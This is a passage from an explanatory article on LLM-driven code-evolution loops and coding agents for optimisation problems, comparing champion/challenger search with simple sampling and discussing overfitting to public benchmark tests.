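|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-shop scheduling, gap to best known | 2.05% | 0.45% | −0.46% |
| Travelling salesman, gap to best known | 2.24% | 0.014% | 0.40% |
| Glass cutting, wasted material | 5.34% | 5.19% | 18.71% |
| Truck loading, gap to best contest result | 0.42% | −0.29% | 21.72% |

On flow-shop scheduling, which arranges jobs that all pass through the same machines in the same order, the new solvers beat the best known results on average. All three agents that tried both approaches did better writing a solver from scratch than improving the supplied one. Lv and colleagues stopped some of the improvement runs at different points, so the effort wasn't equal, but the supplied solver evidently didn't give the agents much of an advantage.

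On the other three problems, however, the agents did much worse when they started without the supplied solvers, which contained expert methods they couldn't reproduce. A fresh start is therefore a useful test for anchoring, but a poor default for a mature codebase.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate versions

The selection score stops rising when the evaluator has reached its ceiling or the champion is overrated. A stall is harder to notice when the selection score keeps rising but performance on new tasks doesn't.

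Pelleriti and colleagues looked for such hidden stalls on ALE-Bench. Its contest problems have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which the original contest used for judging. A system overfitted when its public score rose while its private score fell. They write that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of problems, but by their own counts three did: EvoX on three of eight, OpenEvolve on three of nine, and ShinkaEvolve on two of six. GEPA overfitted on one of seven.

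Some of these losses were only one to three rating points, too small to matter, but others were severe. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a better public score. This difference was not visible in their public progress charts.

The travelling-salesman experiment by Lv and colleagues shows the same problem in a mature solver, which keeps a population of 300 candidate routes and combines them. As a control, the researchers reduced the population to 100 and changed nothing else. On the development problems, all four agents' versions beat this control, with average gaps of 0.003 to 0.008 per cent compared with 0.022. On larger held-out problems, none of the versions beat the control, whose gap was 0.0143 per cent compared with 0.0144 for the best agent's version.

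Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had the best development score with GPT-6 Astra but the worst held-out score of the four agents, at 0.073 per cent. Scores on the development problems still ranked the versions, but that ranking no longer predicted performance on the larger problems. More cycles on the same problems would have helped little. A selection set with some larger problems might have helped. Including the control would have helped too, since changing one number achieved as much as the best agent.

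### Loops against simple sampling

If champions can trap a search, a loop might do as well without choosing one. Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple methods against more elaborate systems:

- Independent sampling sends the same prompt to the model many times and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors and asks for another batch. Scores play no part in the selection.

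Both methods use the scores only at the end, to pick a winner. The table shows how often each method matched or beat the system it was compared with.

| Tasks | Budget | Compared with | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
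| Ten ALE-Bench problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In a fourth test, independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve designed scaffolds that answer competition mathematics questions. Independent sampling tested 50 scaffolds and ShinkaEvolve about 60, and their winners showed no clear difference. Both winners did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The scores were so noisy that the methods had largely selected lucky scaffolds. When the researchers retested the top fifth of the independent samples more carefully, they found one that did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers.

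These results seriously challenge complicated search methods, but they are weaker evidence against building on earlier work. Sequential sampling, which shows the model earlier programs, did better than independent sampling on the mathematical bounds and the competitions. Cost also limits the evidence, since ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each mathematical problem.

Part of the apparent advantage of elaborate systems may come from their prompts. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as using SciPy to optimise the radii. It found the best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a plain prompt.

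#### The case for accumulated edits

In most of these tasks, a model can write the whole program in one reply. In a large repository, a major improvement may need more edits than one reply could contain. Suppose an improvement consists of five edits, and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right. If every attempt starts from scratch, all five edits will be right about once in 100,000 attempts. A loop that keeps each correct edit needs about 50 attempts, ten for each edit.

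This advantage depends on the benchmark detecting each correct edit on its own. If the score rises only when all five edits are in place, it provides no basis for keeping the first four. SATLUTION's agents accumulated useful changes, but Yu and colleagues didn't compare the result with independent attempts.

None of the studies cited here has tested this argument by comparing independent sampling with a champion/challenger loop on a large repository with equal budgets. In a fair test, several agents would each start from a copy of the original code and work without seeing the others' results. Their total cost, including benchmark runs, would equal the loop's. The researchers would then compare the best independent version with the loop's champion on held-out tasks.

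In a November 2026 study by Lv and colleagues, agents could edit complete solvers. With both systems using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a coding agent that planned its own work beat OpenEvolve's fixed procedure on three of four problems. On the travelling-salesman problem, the agent's gap was 0.020 per cent, against 0.041 for OpenEvolve. On power-grid maintenance scheduling, it was 2.41 per cent against 2.66, on the six instances that every method solved reliably. On glass cutting, only the agent improved the supplied solver. OpenEvolve had the smaller gap on flow-shop scheduling, at 0.91 per cent against the agent's 1.08.

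This suggests that an agent benefits from choosing what to edit and test, particularly in a complicated solver. But the study had no independent-sampling arm, and an equal number of benchmark evaluations doesn't guarantee equal use of model calls or computing time. The glass-cutting and truck-loading results do show how much accumulated work can help, since no agent starting from scratch came close to the supplied solvers, but people had done most of that work.
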